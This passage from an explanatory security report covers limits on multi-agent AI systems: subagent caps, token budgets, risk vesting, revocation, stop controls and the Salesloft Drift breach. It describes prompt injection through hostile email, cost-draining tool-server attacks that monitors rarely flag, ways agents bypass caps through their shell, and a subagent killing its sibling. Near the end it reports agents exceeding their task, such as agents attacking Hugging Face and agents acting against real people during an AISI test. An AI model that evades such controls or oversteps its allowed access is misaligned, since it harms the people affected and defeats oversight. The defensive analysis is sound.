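Giving each agent a narrow credential also doesn't limit how many agents can have the same permission. If the mail reader may start subagents and give each of them its permission to reply, an attacker who compromises it can use a hundred subagents to send messages at once, each with a valid token.

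## How much do caps on the number and depth of subagents help?

Caps stop a compromised agent from creating a hundred subagents, which slows the attacker down and limits the bill, but they don't narrow what any one agent may do. Even if the mail reader may start only five subagents, each one can still send the contents of the inbox to the attacker. The danger depends more on how many agents hold authority than on how many exist, but current products cap the number of agents regardless of their authority.

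### How fast a tree of agents grows

If every agent may create b subagents and the chain may go down to depth d, the largest possible number of agents, including the orchestrator, is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

A cap of five subagents per agent and a depth of 3 allows up to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. A cap of three subagents and a depth of 2 allows 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. Most of the agents are at the deepest level, so removing a level has a large effect. Lowering the depth limit from 3 to 2 reduces the 156 agents to 31, while lowering the cap on subagents from five to four reduces them to 85.

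The number of agents determines how fast an attacker can work. At one call every two seconds, 13 agents can make 3,900 calls before a 10-minute token expires, and 156 agents can make 46,800. A single agent could make as many calls as the 156, but it would need 26 hours and a way to renew its token. Caps therefore slow an attack, which helps only if credentials expire or someone can shut the agents down.

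The invented firm's invoice job needs only the orchestrator and its three subagents. The mail reader has no reason to create subagents, so its cap should be zero. A single cap for the whole system would have to be high enough for the orchestrator, which would let the mail reader create subagents too.

### Caps in current products

In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, *Create custom subagents* gives a default depth limit of 3. An ordinary subagent at the limit doesn't get the tool that creates subagents, so hostile text can't make it use that tool. A firm can also withhold the tool from a particular subagent, such as the mail reader.

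OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth limit of 1 for Codex and recommends keeping it unless a job needs deeper delegation. With a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate can lead to repeated fan-out. The document bases this recommendation on cost, delay and predictability rather than security.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes a research system for answering questions about very long documents. The parent agent writes a script that starts subagents in parallel, and each subagent can do the same. The system limits depth, but the number of subagents depends on the size of the job and can reach the thousands. OpenClaw, by contrast, limits how many subagents each agent can have at once, according to its documentation.

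| Software | Date | Default depth limit | Default limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 running at once in a session |
| OpenAI Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 agent threads open at once |
| OpenClaw | September 2026 | Configurable | 5 active subagents per agent |
| Recursive Agent Harnesses | June 2026 | 3 | None |

A limit per agent is much looser than a limit per session. With OpenClaw's five subagents per agent and a depth limit of 3, a session could have 155 subagents active at once, because each nested orchestrator has its own limit of five. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session. If it applied to each agent instead, a depth limit of 3 would allow 8,421 agents.

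Limits on how many agents run at once also don't limit the total. Anthropic sets no maximum on how many subagents Claude Code can create over a session. If each one runs for two minutes, running 20 at a time allows 600 an hour. Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit on simultaneous subagents in sessions that use a setting called ultracode, and a resumed subagent counts toward the limit but can start even when the limit has been reached.

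Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a separate Claude Code feature for larger jobs, in which Claude writes a script that directs many subagents at once. A third-party guide from July 2026, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, gives the separate limits for these subagents as 16 at a time and 1,000 per run. The limit of 1,000 restricts the total, but it is meant to catch runaway loops and is far too high to contain an attacker.

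A cap works only if it covers every way of creating an agent. In Lumer and Paul's system, the model's provider limits how many tool calls the agent can make in one turn, but that limit doesn't apply to a script the agent runs through its shell. An agent with shell access may also be able to start a new copy of the agent program, which a counter inside the first copy wouldn't include. A quota on the whole container's processes and memory is a useful second limit because it applies however the agent starts its subagents. The firm also has to keep the cap's settings where the agent can't edit them.

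### Runaway cost

An attacker can run up a large bill without stealing anything. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool server that turned a simple request into a series of long tool calls and then returned the correct result. Across six models, the attack typically raised output to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request. Tokens are the small units of text that providers charge for. The largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. Other work on the same computers slowed by about half.

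The attack was hard to notice because the user still got the right answer. Three monitors, which examined either the model's output or the full record of the task, each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Limits on tokens and tool calls kept the cost down but didn't prevent the attack, since the malicious server could still use up whatever the limits allowed.

These experiments ran in a simulator. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a similar attack in a working OpenClaw installation with commercial models and real billing. The attack used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as an ordinary request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the cost of a request from about 2 cents to 29 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most demanding version of the attack raised the cost from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent didn't return the expected result.

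The two sets of figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 658-fold increase compares output tokens with a very short normal answer. A real OpenClaw request already uses thousands of input tokens for instructions and tool descriptions, so the same extra work increases the total by a smaller proportion. The models in the real installation also wrote short programs to do some of the tedious work. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the growing context at every step, which limiting the length of the model's answers wouldn't prevent.

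Both attacks worked on a single agent, so caps on fan-out and depth would not have helped. In a delegation chain, these caps limit how much an attacker can multiply the damage. If every agent fell for an attack that used 60,000 tokens, a tree of 13 agents would use 780,000 tokens and a tree of 156 would use about 9.4 million. To limit the total reliably, a firm needs one budget that all the agents share.

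### A token budget that retries can't renew

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built around a token budget. Software outside the agent divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a token allowance, based on how much similar work used in normal runs. Each subtask gets its allowance only once, so the agent can't get more by retrying, restarting or changing its name. It also can't create extra subtasks with their own allowances. In a delegation chain, the same rule would make new subagents share their parent's allowance.

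Every call to the model goes through a gateway. Before sending a call, the gateway reserves the most tokens that the call could use. Afterwards it charges the actual amount and returns the rest. If H is the limit for the whole task, the gateway keeps this equation true at all times:

H = tokens spent + tokens reserved for calls in progress + tokens still available

The total therefore can't exceed H as long as the attacker can't bypass the gateway and the provider enforces the maximum length of each answer.

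Chen and colleagues compared this system with an agent that had the same fixed subtasks but no budgets. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of ordinary customer-service tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows how both did under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Tasks completed without budgets | Tasks completed with budgets |
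|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool outputs | 912,800 | About 210,000 | Slightly more | 3 percentage points fewer |
| Unwanted text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence saved 76.9% of the tokens in the first attack but only 5.1% in the last, where there was little extra token use to prevent. In the second attack, it saved 22.5% of the tokens but left many tasks unfinished. An attacker who wants to stop the firm's work, rather than run up its bill, can exploit a strict budget.

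To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues keep a separate reserve for subtasks that run out of tokens or stall. All the subtasks share the reserve, and nothing can refill it. Under attack, the system completed 21% to 31% of tasks without the reserve and 55% to 64% with it, depending on the type of attack. A firm that sets a hard limit should also plan how interrupted work can continue.

The design suits repetitive jobs with known steps, such as the weekly invoices. It is harder to apply to open-ended work, because the software has to know the subtasks and how to check their results before the agent starts. It also limits only token use, and a compromised payment agent can release a false transfer with very few tokens.

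### The authority reproduction number

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, distinguishes creating an agent from giving it the power to do serious harm. A subagent that can only read a copy of some files and suggest changes uses computing time but can't put those changes into effect. The danger comes from subagents that hold real authority and can create others that hold it too.

The paper measures this with the authority reproduction number, R. It is the average number of subagents each agent creates, multiplied by the share of them that receive authority:

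R = subagents per agent × share given authority

The idea resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Chains of authority tend to die out if the equivalent number for delegation is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1.

Suppose each agent with authority creates six subagents on average, and has a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm itself. The number of subagents varies according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. Let p be the 0.001 chance and h the chance that the whole tree causes no harm. For that to happen, the agent at the top must cause no harm, which has probability 1 − p, and neither may any of the trees below it. This gives

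h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1))

The total risk is 1 − h. Both sides contain h because, with no depth limit, each subagent's tree has the same chances as the whole. With a depth limit, the same calculation works one level at a time, starting from the deepest. It gives these risks:

| Share given authority | R | Total risk at depth limit 1 | Total risk at depth limit 3 | Total risk with no depth limit |
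|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.16% | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1/6 | 1 | 0.20% | 0.40% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.81% | 58% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.70% | 22% | 99.7% |

When R is 0.6, a tree has an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents with authority, so the total risk is 2.5 × 0.1% = 0.25%. When R is 1, every chain eventually ends, but some trees grow very large first. For small p, the risk is then close to √(2p), which gives 4.5%, slightly above the exact figure. When R is 1.5, there is a 58% chance that authority keeps passing down forever, in which case an agent will eventually fail because each one has some chance of failing.

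Making each agent safer helps much less when R is high. If p falls tenfold to 0.0001, the risk without caps also falls tenfold, to 0.025%, when R is 0.6, but only to 1.4% when R is 1. When R is 1.5, the risk stays at about 58% because almost all of it comes from the chance that the tree never stops growing.

A cap on fan-out can therefore restrict the wrong thing. An agent that creates two subagents and gives both authority has an R of 2. One that creates six and gives authority to a tenth of them on average has an R of 0.6, so it is safer despite creating more. In Lumer and Paul's system, every subagent has the same tools as its parent, so the share of subagents with authority is 1 whenever those tools can do serious harm. Codex subagents inherit the session's sandbox policy by default. The main way to lower the share is to give subagents separate credentials.

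### What a depth limit does and doesn't guarantee

Real systems have depth limits or eventually run out of money, so no chain of authority can continue forever and the 58% floor doesn't apply to them directly. With a depth limit of 3 and an R of 1.5, the risk is 0.81%, and it falls towards zero as each agent becomes safer.

But the risk at a given depth limit also depends on what share of the subagents receive authority. At a depth of 3, the risk is 0.22% if a tenth of them do and 22% if they all do, so a firm that knows only its depth limit can't tell which figure is closer to its own. A limit of 1 is much safer in the worst case, at 0.70%, which supports Codex's default for jobs that don't need further delegation.

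The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, which is optimistic when they all run the same model. Wang gives the example of a shared defect that makes harm certain. If there is a 2% chance of such a defect, the total risk is at least 2%, however low R is and however rarely the agents fail for other reasons.

The reproduction number also depends on the assumption that each subagent has the same fixed chance of receiving authority. An attacker who controls the parent would request authority for all of them, raising the share with authority to 1. The firm can rely on a lower share only if software outside the model decides which subagents get authority. The reproduction number is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real system will fail.

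### Charging for authority instead of for agents

Wang proposes a shared risk budget, called "Progressive Risk Vesting", instead of a hard cap. Subagents start in a sandbox where they can explore without using the budget. When one requests an action that could cause serious harm, a governor, which is software outside the model, estimates the risk and deducts it from the budget. If too little remains, the governor rejects the request.

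In the invented firm, subagents could read invoices, compare them with orders and prepare transfers without using any of the budget, but releasing a transfer would use part of it. Suppose the firm accepts a 1% chance of a serious error in the whole run and counts each release as 0.05%. The agents can then release up to 20 transfers, whether the orchestrator has created three subagents or a hundred. The mail reader would also use part of the budget when it reads confidential messages, if the firm counts a leak as serious harm.

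The governor must deduct the charge before an action takes place and deduct a further charge for a second attempt. Even requests that a person has approved must pass through it. A parent can give its subagents part of its remaining budget, but the total it spends and gives away can't exceed what it had. This last rule prevents several subagents from each spending the same remaining budget, which Muruaga's model allows.

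Wang proves that these rules limit the total risk. Let δ be the budget for the whole run and aᵢ the charge for action i. The theorem has two conditions:

- Given everything known before the governor approves action i, the chance that the action causes serious harm is at most aᵢ.
- The charges a₁ + a₂ + … never exceed δ.

The chance of any serious harm in the run is then at most δ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true even when the events are related, so the agents' failures don't have to be independent. The tree can have any shape and needs no depth limit, although the firm still needs a separate limit on computing costs.

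The theorem assumes that charges are accurate, but charges that are accurate on average can be wrong for the actions agents choose. Suppose half of the proposed transfers carry no risk and half carry a 0.1% risk. A monitor that reports the average, 0.05%, is correct for the whole group. If the orchestrator handles routine invoices another way and sends only the suspicious ones to be released, every release carries a 0.1% risk. At that charge of 0.05%, twenty releases still use up exactly the 1% budget, but the chance of serious harm can be almost 2%.

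This can happen without an attacker, and an attacker who controls the choice can make it worse. The charge has to reflect everything the agents used to select the action, and Wang doesn't show how to calculate such a charge. Doing so is very hard for prompt injection. Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded far more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than a fixed list of attacks did, so a firm that based its charges on the fixed list would badly underestimate its risk.

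The budget lets agents consider more options before they act than a charge for every new subagent would. Wang simulated 200,000 episodes in which a parent chose the best of several proposals, with a total budget of 5% and a charge of 1%. Charging for every subagent allowed at most five proposals. When only the chosen one was charged for, the best number of proposals was 14, and the average result was 5.75% better after subtracting a small penalty for the computing each proposal used.

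The simulation used random numbers to represent the quality of each proposal and included no language model or attacker. The rest of Wang's evidence is also mathematical or simulated, and Wang says the paper doesn't estimate the safety of deployed agents. Wang proposes a trial on AgentDojo's banking tasks that would compare the risk budget with unrestricted creation of subagents and with a charge for each subagent.

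A firm can use part of the idea without estimating probabilities. If every release counts equally against the risk budget, the budget is simply a limit on the number of releases. The invented firm could allow 20 transfers per run and have the payment service's enforcement point count them across all agents. An attacker then couldn't get more transfers by creating more subagents, but the limit wouldn't establish a particular level of safety, since any of the 20 could be false.

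## Can one agent be cut off while the others keep working?

A firm can cut off one agent and leave the rest running if that agent has its own credential and all its actions pass through an enforcement point. Once the firm revokes the credential, the enforcement point refuses the agent's next call. This is harder when workflows share an agent, because cutting it off can stop work unrelated to the attack. The agent may also have handed work to a queue or a scheduler, which will carry it out even after the agent is cut off.

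### Waiting for expiry and revoking at once

The simplest method is to stop renewing the agent's token and wait for it to expire. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take up to 1,200 more with a 60-minute token and up to 100 with a 5-minute token. It reaches these maximums only if it received a new token just before someone noticed the attack. If someone notices at a random point in the token's life, the average is half as many.

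Short token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the token service. An agent with a 5-minute token must renew it twelve times an hour instead of once, and if the service fails, every agent in the firm stops within five minutes. Short lifetimes also don't cut off a compromised agent unless someone stops its renewals, because a token service with no record of the attack will keep issuing it new tokens.

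With active revocation, the token service marks a token as invalid before it expires. This takes effect immediately if the enforcement point checks every call with the token service. Many enforcement points check only the signature and expiry time, which needs no network request, so they have to fetch a list of revoked tokens periodically. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for v × (TTL + δ) further actions, where v is the agent's rate of action, TTL ("time to live") is how long an authorisation stays valid without a new check, and δ is the delay before notice of the revocation arrives. If enforcement points refresh their list every 30 seconds and a revocation takes 10 seconds to reach the list, an agent taking 20 actions a minute can take about 13 more.

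Revocation is much faster than expiry, but it fails if the message doesn't get through. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that covers both withdrawing authority and promptly notifying the enforcement points. Expiry needs no message, so a short lifetime is a good backstop. Neither method undoes actions taken before the alarm. If the firm takes half an hour to notice the attack, the agent will already have taken 600 actions.

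### Whom to cut off when workflows share an agent

In the invented firm, the ledger agent works for the invoice orchestrator and also for the agent that runs the month-end closing. Suppose it has a subagent of its own, a rate agent that looks up exchange rates. The firm discovers that an attacker controls the invoice orchestrator and wants to end that orchestrator's hold on the ledger agent. It has three options:

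| What the firm revokes | Effect on the invoice run | Effect on the month-end closing |
|---|---|---|
| A node: all the authority the ledger agent holds | The ledger agent stops | The ledger agent stops |
| A subtree: the authority of the ledger agent and every agent below it | The ledger agent and the rate agent stop | Both stop |
| An edge: only the invoice orchestrator's delegation to the ledger agent | The ledger agent can no longer act for the invoice run | Both agents keep working |

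Whether the firm should revoke the node or only the edge depends on what the attacker controls. If the hostile text has reached the ledger agent's context, or a thief has its key, the firm should revoke the node, because a compromised agent shouldn't be closing the books either. Liu and colleagues also consider node revocation suitable for a stolen key. If only the orchestrator is compromised, revoking the edge is enough, and the ledger agent can keep closing the books.

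It is hard to know whether the ledger agent has been compromised too, because any message the invoice orchestrator sent it could have carried the attacker's instructions. Separate sessions make it easier to decide what to cut off. If the ledger agent runs one session for invoices and another for the closing, each with its own credential and memory, the firm can end the invoice session and keep the closing session.

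### The every-path rule

Liu and colleagues, who published their method in August 2026, define exactly who should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. An agent loses it only if every path from a root to that agent used the withdrawn delegation. A root is a source of authority that the services already trust, such as the clerk who requests the invoice run. In symbols, the agents that lose authority are

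T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where G is the whole graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn one, reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one path from a root leads to, and the backslash removes the second set from the first.

If the firm withdraws the invoice orchestrator's delegation to the ledger agent, no agent loses all its authority (T(e) is empty), because the ledger agent and the rate agent still have a path through the month-end closing. If it withdraws the clerk's delegation to the invoice orchestrator, the orchestrator, the mail reader and the payment agent lose all their authority, but the ledger agent and the rate agent still have their path through the month-end closing. The firm has to make this calculation separately for each permission. If the ledger agent may approve invoices only because of the invoice run, that permission has only one path, and either withdrawal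 removes it.

Database researchers solved an earlier version of this problem. In 1976, Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade described recursive revocation for System R, an IBM research database in which users could grant access to a table and let the recipient grant it to others. Revoking a grant also removed any later grants that depended on it, as if the first had never existed. In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that their method could take away permissions a user should have kept, because it didn't record repeated grants between the same two people. He corrected the method and proved the new version worked.

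Griffiths and Wade dated every grant, and those dates can affect which agents lose authority. Suppose the invoice orchestrator delegates to the ledger agent at 10:00, the ledger agent starts the rate agent at 10:05, and the closing agent delegates to the ledger agent at 10:10. The firm then withdraws the 10:00 delegation. Under the 1976 rule, the rate agent loses its authority because the ledger agent had no other source of authority at 10:05. The rate agent would keep its authority under the every-path rule. The 1976 rule is more cautious after an attack, because the ledger agent started the rate agent with authority from a compromised orchestrator.

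VERA adds signed records that let one organisation check another's revocation without consulting a central server. Suppose the ledger agent passes credit checks to an agent at an outside firm. A system that revokes only the agents in its own register would leave the credit-check agent's authority intact. In the prototype, checking the signed evidence took about 46 milliseconds for a graph of 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. An enforcement point checks the evidence once for each revocation and stores the result, so ordinary tool calls aren't delayed. Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocation notices to other software.

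### Tests on LangGraph and the problem of simultaneous revocations

To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph 20 times each, producing 500 traces with 2,000 delegations. They then withdrew delegations one at a time and compared revocation methods. In 320 cases, the receiving agent had a second parent. Edge revocation preserved this shared agent in all 320 cases, while node and subtree revocation preserved it in none.

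The 320 cases provide less evidence than they seem to, because the repeats were deterministic. If each repeat contributed the same cases, only 16 were distinct. The result also follows from the definitions, since a rule that spares agents with a second path will spare them in a test. The test does show that ordinary software can collect the necessary records from a running framework.

How much this matters to a firm depends on how often its agents share subagents. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent. In the 18 graphs without loops, subtree revocation produced a different result from the every-path rule for 54.9% of the connections. The workflow graphs show the order in which steps can run, which isn't quite the same as who delegated authority to whom, but they suggest that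 sharing is common.

Revoking several delegations at once can leave an agent running when it should be cut off. Suppose the firm withdraws both of the ledger agent's delegations, one from the invoice orchestrator and one from the closing agent. If a program checks each revocation separately, it finds each time that the ledger agent still has the other delegation. Neither check identifies an agent that has lost authority, so the ledger agent keeps running with no valid source of it. The program should instead remove both delegations from the graph and then look for a surviving path to the ledger agent. It can also process them one at a time, as long as it updates the graph after each one.

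Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four delegations from randomly generated graphs. Combining the separate answers for each delegation missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. They chose sets that led into shared agents, so the rate in real systems could be much lower. But a firm responding to an attack is likely to withdraw several delegations at once, which is when the error would do the most harm.

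### What happens after someone presses "cancel"

Withdrawing an agent's authority is different from stopping its program, and agent frameworks often stop programs badly. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks: LangGraph (Python and JavaScript versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models and recorded whether an action took effect after the framework should have prevented it.

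| Control | Failure | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | A parallel action took effect while the run was waiting for a person's decision | All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action |
| Cancel | A tool completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation | All six |
| Timeout | An action took effect after the deadline | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI |
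| Resume after approval | An action completed before the pause ran a second time | Both versions of LangGraph |

Whether cancellation fails depends on details that an operator can't see. In the Python frameworks, it failed when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of execution that the framework couldn't interrupt. Khan also tested tools written to be interruptible in three of the Python frameworks, and those tools stopped cleanly. In JavaScript, even tools written to be interruptible finished their work after the cancellation.

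Khan tested for the approval failure in 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. During the pause, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. If the payment agent requests approval for one transfer and releases another in the same step, the clerk can reject the first but is too late to stop the second.

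Language models sometimes propose such combinations. In tasks designed to allow them, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. In a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. An attacker can still trigger it by injecting instructions that request the dangerous combination.

Khan's remedy is to send every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every failure in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change.

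### Fencing every destination

An agent's work can also continue in places that no framework controls. Suppose the payment agent schedules a false transfer for midnight, and the clerk discovers the attack at 4 p.m. The clerk cancels the run, the token service revokes the payment agent's token, and the agent's process exits. The payment service still sends the money at midnight, because it checked the token when it accepted the transfer and doesn't check again. A queued message can also cause harm after the agent is cut off, as can a second token that the agent obtained with the first. Zhou and Zhang add that a retry can repeat an operation when nobody knows whether the first attempt succeeded.

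*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) proposes a way to establish that nothing of this kind remains. It cites Khan's tests as evidence that cancelling an agent isn't enough. Its goal is "root-scoped quiescence", which means that one source of authority, such as the clerk's request, can no longer cause any new effect. Work authorized by a different source may continue.

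The procedure first permanently records that the clerk's request is retired. From then on, the token service refuses to issue or extend any authority under that request. This doesn't affect existing tokens and jobs, so each destination where actions take effect also installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything that depends on the retired request. The fence stops the midnight transfer if the payment service applies it at the point where money leaves the account. But if the service makes its last check when it accepts a transfer, this one has already passed, and the procedure can only record it.

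Each destination then reports which actions it accepted before the fence and which jobs are still open. The system also matches every message sent between services with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry, because two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. To keep working on the month-end closing, the ledger agent needs a new authorisation decision based only on the closing's authority, not just a changed label.

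The result is one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the retired request can cause no further effects at the listed destinations. "Not quiescent" means something is known to be still active, such as a queued transfer. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, for example because a bank doesn't reveal which instructions it is holding. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent".

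Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all of them had the outcome specified in advance:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | A late action took effect after the agent had acknowledged the cancellation |
| Authority retired, but no fence | 1 | A late action took effect; not quiescent |
| Authority retired and destination fenced | 2 | The late action failed; quiescent |
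| The same, after a restart or with an out-of-date process | 2 | The late action failed; quiescent |
| Shared work moved to another source of authority | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Two actions accepted shortly before the fence | 1 | The system accounted for both; quiescent |
| A job or message still open | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A destination that was opaque or had no fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
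| Altered records, invalid requests or incomplete authority | 4 | The system refused them |

The first three rows are the most informative because the same late action arrived in each. It succeeded after a cancellation and after the authority was retired, and failed only when the destination had a fence. The tests ran on one computer with simulated destinations, so they show that the logic works but not that real mail, payment and scheduling services can supply the evidence the logic needs.

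That evidence will often be hard to get, because the firm has to list every destination in advance, and each destination must offer a fence and a reliable account of its open work. In the MCP and A2A protocols, cancellation is only a request that the other side will try to honour. A firm applying the procedure today would probably get "indeterminate" whenever an outside service was involved. That result is still more useful than a false assurance, because it shows which service someone has to phone.

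### Restricting a branch while its credentials stay valid

Revocation is a drastic response to an alarm that may be false. Khan and Syed propose a milder one in *Agent-ZTA*, published in November 2026. Agents keep their credentials, but the enforcement point allows them to do less while part of their chain is under suspicion. At any moment, the permitted actions are

actions delegated to the agent ∩ actions allowed in the branch's current mode ∩ actions allowed by policy given the condition of the agents involved

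where ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. A branch is the part of a workflow that depends on a particular delegation path, and its mode is normal, restricted or "jail". In jail mode, an agent might be able to read approved diagnostic material but not to change data, publish anything or delegate further. Since the rule only intersects sets, no report about an agent's condition can ever give it more than its original authority.

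Suspicion of one agent can spread both up and down the delegation chain. If a monitor reports that the invoice orchestrator has been behaving strangely, the ledger agent might still be allowed to read entries for the invoice run but not write them. If the report concerns the mail reader, the orchestrator's work on that batch of invoices becomes suspect because it relied on the mail reader's output. The month-end closing continues unless it depends on the affected work.

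Unlike revocation, this lets the firm return the branch to normal after a false alarm without issuing new credentials or restarting the agents. The firm can therefore act on weaker signals.

Khan and Syed work through their examples by hand and report no experiments. They also don't compare the design with an ordinary policy system that receives the same warnings. The design depends entirely on a separate monitor to detect the compromise, so if the monitor misses the hostile email, every agent stays in normal mode. It also doesn't interrupt actions already in progress, so a scheduled transfer would still need a fence.

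When a required report is missing or too old, the enforcement point refuses the action. This is the safe choice, but an attacker who can block the monitor's reports could stop legitimate work.

### Who may stop whom

An attacker could misuse the power to stop agents. For example, a compromised subagent with that power could shut down another that is checking invoices for fraud.

Cai and colleagues showed that OpenClaw didn't prevent one subagent from terminating another. They had the main agent create two subagents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and one to update the price every 10 seconds for an hour. They then told the reporting agent, in ordinary language, to terminate the updating agent. It found the updating agent and ended it mid-task, although the main agent hadn't authorised either subagent to stop the other.

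Once an agent decided to stop its sibling, nothing in the framework checked whether it was allowed to. The experimenters instructed the agent to do this, so the result doesn't show how often hostile text would persuade an agent to do the same. The attack doesn't apply to Hermes and Agent Zero, whose subagents have no continuing session in which to receive such an instruction.

Cai and colleagues propose that only an agent's direct parent or the main agent should be able to stop it. If a sibling tries, the framework would suspend the request and ask their shared parent. This would have protected the updating agent. But the check has to cover every way of ending a program, and an agent with shell access may be able to kill another agent's process through the operating system. Running each agent in its own container prevents this.

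Asking a parent agent whether to stop one of its subagents doesn't help if the parent is compromised. An attacker who controlled the invoice orchestrator could approve the termination of any of its subagents, or refuse to stop one working for the attacker. A person or monitoring system outside the chain therefore needs the power to stop any agent, including the orchestrator, and no agent should be able to block that. An agent that monitors others shouldn't be a subagent of the orchestrator it monitors.

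VERA accepts the withdrawal of a delegation only if the organisation responsible for the parent agent has signed it. In the LangGraph tests, it rejected all 500 attempts by unauthorised signers. However, an attacker who holds the parent organisation's signing key could still withdraw the delegation.

### The Salesloft Drift case

In August 2025, several companies had to decide how much to cut off during an attack. Drift is an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to their other systems, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. An attacker stole the OAuth tokens for these connections, so they didn't need to manipulate the chat agent.

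Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thief exported large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported possible access to the data of "a small number of customers".

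The companies cut off more and more over the following days:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift altogether |
| 28 August, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disabled its connections to all Salesloft products |
| 28 August | Google revoked the tokens of Drift Email and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
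| 7 September | Salesforce restored the Salesloft connections, except Drift |

Even the first step cut off every customer's Drift connection to Salesforce, whether or not the attacker had used it. It also left some routes open. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

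Revoking Drift's tokens couldn't undo the theft of other credentials, either. The attacker had searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake, which would keep working after Drift lost access. Google told customers to find and replace any such secrets. It also recommended shorter Salesforce sessions, so that a stolen session would expire sooner.

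Cutting off every Salesloft product was far broader than withdrawing one delegation and disrupted work for about ten days. Customers who used Salesloft to manage their sales calls and emails could no longer exchange records with Salesforce automatically. On its status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft told them to import new contacts from spreadsheet files instead. Salesforce had acknowledged that disabling Drift that morning might cause disruption. In its *Security Advisories*, it described the wider cut-off as precautionary.

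The precaution was reasonable because on 28 August nobody could yet rule out that the intruder had reached Salesloft's other products. Cybersecurity Dive reported that investigators later traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the intruder had entered between March and June. Access to the company's code could have let the intruder reach any of its products. Salesforce reconnected the other products only after the security firm Mandiant had validated Salesloft's repairs.

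Salesforce's *Security Advisory* on Klue Battlecards, another outside app with suspicious activity, describes a narrower cut-off in which the company disabled only that app's connection. A precise cut-off depends on records that show which credentials an attacker could have reached. Without them, a firm has to choose between disconnecting too much and leaving the attacker a way in.

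## What harm is still possible when every limit holds?

An attacker can still steal money from the invented firm even when all four limits work as designed. The mail reader passes on the false bank details in the hostile email, the ledger agent approves the invoice because it matches a real order, and the payment agent pays the attacker with its own valid credential.

The mail reader's session shares no files with any other, its credential covers only 3 actions, and it starts no subagents. Every step of the theft is an action the firm permits. The firm could cut off any of these agents within seconds, but it has no reason to until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

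An agent can stay within every limit and still cause harm by using access it already has to go beyond its task. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. In a containment failure, an agent defeats a security control, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an authority failure in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test. AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that the agents stayed inside their sandbox but acted against real people and organisations, using internet access that was wider than their task needed.

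### Misuse of a single permitted action

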